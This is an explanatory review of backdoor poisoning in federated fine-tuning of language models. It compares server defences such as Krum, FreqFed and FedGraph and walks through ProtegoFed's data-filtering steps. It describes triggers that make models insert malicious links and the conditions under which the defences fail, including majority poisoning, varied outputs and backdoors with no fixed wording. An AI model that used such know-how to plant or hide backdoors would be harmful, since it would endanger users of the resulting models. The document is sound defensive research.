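Zhao and colleagues tested Krum, FreqFed and FoundationFL while varying the share of affected clients. FreqFed converts the updates into frequency components and filters them by clustering. FoundationFL adds synthetic updates to the real ones and then applies a robust rule such as the median.

When fewer than half of the clients were affected, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero but lowered main-task accuracy by 1 to 2%. FoundationFL did not stop the backdoor, whose success rate rose with the share of affected clients, as it did without a defence. Once most clients were affected, all three defences failed. Krum and FreqFed rely on the typical update being clean, which is no longer true when most clients are affected.

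Even when fewer than half of the clients are malicious, how well these filters work may depend on the set-up. Chen and colleagues tested FreqFed with up to four malicious clients out of ten and unevenly distributed data. On backdoors that made Llama 2 express negative opinions, it caught only 23% of the malicious updates and rejected 52% of the honest ones. Their own method, FedGraph, links clients whose updates point in similar directions and looks for clients in unusual positions in the resulting network. It caught 95.5% of the malicious updates and rejected 2.3% of the honest ones, but it too assumes that most clients are honest.

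Poison spread across many clients is a problem for any server that scores clients one at a time. Each client follows the rules and submits a useful model, so its validation score should be normal. If every client is affected, the server is only comparing backdoored models with one another. Recomputing the average without one client does not help either, even if the server had triggered questions to test with, because the other clients still supply the backdoor. Leaving out one client in ten would probably change the attack success rate very little, so each client's measured effect would be small. Even a server that identified all the affected clients could not reject them, because nobody would be left to train the model.

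### How ProtegoFed finds poisoned examples

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, therefore remove poisoned examples from the clients' data and keep the clients. Their paper, from March 2026, shares its first two authors with the February study. The method runs once, before training begins:

1. Each client computes a separate gradient for every training example, using only one adapter matrix in the model's last layer.
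2. It applies a cosine transform, which rewrites each gradient as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
3. It reduces the results to two dimensions, clusters them, and sends the server the centre of the largest cluster. The centre is an average in the original frequency space and does not correspond to any single example.
4. The server clusters these centres, averages those in the largest group, and sends the result back to all the clients.
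5. Each client adds this global centre to its own data, clusters again, and trains only on the examples in the same cluster as the global centre.

The cosine transform helps because a backdoored model learns to give one fixed output for many different inputs. Earlier research found that networks learn such a mapping mainly through low frequencies, and faster than they learn ordinary answers.

The exchange with the server corrects mistakes by clients that have too few examples or too many poisoned ones. If 70% of a client's examples are poisoned, its largest cluster is the poisoned one, and on its own the client would keep it. If the other clients' centres are mostly clean, the global centre falls in this client's smaller, clean cluster, and the client keeps that one instead.

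In one test of ProtegoFed, 10% of the data was poisoned on 40% of the clients, and 70% was poisoned on the rest. The more heavily poisoned clients were split into two equal groups with different triggers and outputs. Almost half of all the data was poisoned. Clients working alone found 11.09% of the poisoned examples, while ProtegoFed found 98.76%. The method fails when most of the data on every client is poisoned.

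The main experiments used four question sets and 25 clients, each with 10% of its data poisoned. The four types of trigger were rare strings, a whole sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and text in the style of the Bible. Every trigger was meant to produce the same invitation to click on a malicious link. ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to 0.00% for all 16 combinations of trigger and question set. With rare strings on WebQA, one of the question sets, the attack success rate was 96.75% under Krum, 98.23% under FreqFed and 89.71% under FoundationFL.

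Main-task accuracy with ProtegoFed was higher than without a defence in nine of the 16 cases, and never more than a point lower. When there was no poison, filtering lowered accuracy by 0.58 to 0.90 points. The whole procedure took about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of the training time.

### Clean accuracy with and without poison

The February study and ProtegoFed both report the global model's clean accuracy. Neither tested a validation score, so these accuracy results support the argument about validation scores only indirectly.

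ProtegoFed's figures are more useful because they include a run without poisoned data. That run apparently used Vicuna-7B, as the other runs did. The table gives main-task accuracy in per cent, with no defence applied.

| Questions | No poison | Rare strings | Sentence | Combined words | Bible style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 45.86 | 46.36 | 45.72 | 45.08 | 41.63 |
| FreebaseQA | 64.95 | 62.25 | 62.95 | 61.45 | 65.30 |
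| CoQA | 73.09 | 74.10 | 72.09 | 71.49 | 74.50 |
| NQ | 74.80 | 74.55 | 74.55 | 73.85 | 75.70 |

The attack success rate was above 78% in all but two of the 16 cases, both with combined words. Accuracy was lower with poison in 11 cases and higher in five, with an average change of −0.8 points. On CoQA and NQ, the accuracy changes were small and went in both directions. A server might notice the losses on FreebaseQA and the 4.2-point loss with Bible style on WebQA if it had the clean model to compare with.

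The global figures also don't show how much accuracy varies among clients' submissions. *FedLNS* (2026) says honest updates to federated language models vary substantially, but this refers to the updates themselves, not their scores. FedLNS, FedGraph and Safe-FedLLM all look for malicious clients in the weights rather than in the scores.

Chen and colleagues compare the quality of generated text under different defences, but their figures are hard to use. They report a perplexity of 255,749 for plain averaging. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that assigned equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens would score 32,000. Either these models had stopped working or the measurement was faulty.

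### Backdoors without a fixed output

ProtegoFed needs honest clients willing to filter their own data. When 40% of clients were malicious and sent false centres, the honest clients still found 99.49% of their poisoned examples, but the malicious clients' updates gave the backdoor a success rate of 40.29%. Adding FreqFed on the server reduced that rate to zero. The two defences address different sources of poison, so a federation could reasonably use both.

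It is less clear how well ProtegoFed would work against an attacker who knows its method. Zhao and colleagues tried linking one trigger to four different outputs, which should make the poisoned gradients look more like ordinary ones. ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poisoned examples. However, the attack succeeded 0.75% of the time even without a defence, so the test provides little evidence of how well ProtegoFed detects backdoors that work.

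Many harmful behaviours have no fixed wording. A model that criticises a certain company whenever a prompt mentions it would write a different answer each time, unlike one that always adds the same link. The frequency argument depends on many inputs leading to one output, so it may not hold for such a backdoor. ProtegoFed's experiments did not include one.
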